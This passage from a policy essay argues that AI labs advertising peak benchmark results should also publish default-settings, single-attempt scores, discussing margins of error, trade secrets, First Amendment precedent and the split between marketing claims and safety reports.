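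Laboratories could also stop quoting scores wherever the gap is embarrassing, just as an amplifier maker can avoid the FTC's rule by not advertising watts. Forecasters would then lose the maximal result as well. This is probably the largest hidden drawback of tying the duty to advertising, and it is a reason to keep the second test cheap to run.

Results go out of date quickly, and laws take longer to change. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with". A rule can allow for this by specifying the form of the disclosure and leaving the choice of benchmark open. An automatic test can produce a default-settings score on the day of release. SB 53 already requires a new report when a developer substantially modifies a model. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the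 Commerce Department would have to define a substantial modification and would revoke the licence of an independent assessor whose methods had become obsolete.

Small, silent updates are harder to handle. SPEC's 1.75% limit wouldn't work for AI models, because a test with a 5-point margin of error wouldn't detect a change that small. A quarterly retest would at least detect large changes.

The same margins address the complaint about false precision. If two models scored 68% and 70% in independent tests, each with a margin of 5 points, the margin on the difference would be about 7 points, so the scores wouldn't show which model is better. Putting the margin next to the score helps statisticians more than shoppers. Rounding to the nearest 5% in advertisements might do more good, though it would also hide some real differences.

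### Trade secrets and compelled speech

Both state laws let developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, as long as they describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A default-settings score should rarely need this protection, because any paying customer could measure it. The scaffold behind a maximal result may well be secret, but the company doesn't have to explain how it works, since buyers mainly need to know that it is custom and not for sale.

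Trade secrets are a much better objection to a figure weighted by customer usage, because usage records would show competitors which industries a lab serves and how fast each is growing.

An American rule would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as to silence them. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require a lawyer who advertised that clients owed no fee unless they won to disclose that losing clients might still owe court costs. Under that ruling, states may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the court refused to apply that lenient standard to notices that California required in pregnancy clinics, partly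 because the notices described the state's services rather than the clinics' own.

Requiring a second score beside an advertised one looks much more like the first case, because the score is a fact about the seller's own product and a company that objects can stop advertising the original score. A lab could more easily challenge an official figure for "ordinary work" by arguing that the choice of tasks and weights is the government's opinion. Requiring a company to publish a figure when it has advertised nothing would also be harder to defend as a way of preventing deception.

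### Could buyers test for themselves?

Large buyers can and should test models themselves. A bank that tests a model on its own documents will learn more than it could from any public score. NIST (2026) published AI 200-2 in August partly to help such buyers, and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations.

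This is an expensive way for everyone else to learn the same thing. If a thousand small firms each ran the invented benchmark five times at default settings, they would spend a total of $1.1 million on a measurement that the laboratory could publish for $1,100. Most of them wouldn't run it, because they have no answer key and nobody to write one. Investors and newspaper readers won't run a benchmark either. Published scores would also help the bank, which can't try every model and needs a way to choose a shortlist.

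### Separate duties for advertisements and safety reports

Rules on marketing claims and rules on safety reports should require different figures from the same lab. An advertisement should describe the product that customers can buy, with its safeguards on and its usual settings. A safety report has to cover what the model could do for a determined attacker, as it does under the EU's code.

Astra's 100% on ExploitBench therefore belongs in a safety report but not in an advertisement, and a score of zero on the same test at default settings should never be the only number in a safety report. The rules on secrecy should also differ between safety reports and advertisements, because a laboratory may have good reason to withhold details of how its model broke into a network, while a company that can't reveal the conditions behind an advertised score can leave the score out.

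One document often serves both purposes. SB 53 lets developers include their transparency report in a system card, which also typically contains many of the benchmark scores that journalists quote. A marketing rule would therefore have to depend on how the company uses a score. It would apply to a number at the top of a launch page but not to the same number in a system card's appendix.

Premise 4 holds for a narrow requirement to publish a workload figure. A large lab that promotes a peak result on an automatically graded benchmark would also have to show the single-attempt score at default settings, with the cost of each. The extra runs are cheap, and readers would no longer have to work out ordinary performance from footnotes. Companies that sell agents for unsupervised work should probably also have to report the share of tasks their agents solve on every run.

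AI labs should not yet have to publish a single official figure for ordinary work, because there are no agreed tasks or weights for it and human marking would be expensive. For work that only people can judge, voluntary reports are better for now.

Even the narrow duty assumes that buyers choose better models when they see both scores, which no one has tested. An experiment could settle much of that question before any law passed. Researchers could show one group of business buyers the usual launch table and another group the same table with default-settings scores added, then compare how well each group's chosen models did on the buyers' own work. If the second group's models did no better, there would be little reason to make the laboratories publish more than they do today. If they did better, the FTC could write a rule as it did for amplifiers, or a state could add the score to the transparency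 reports it already requires.
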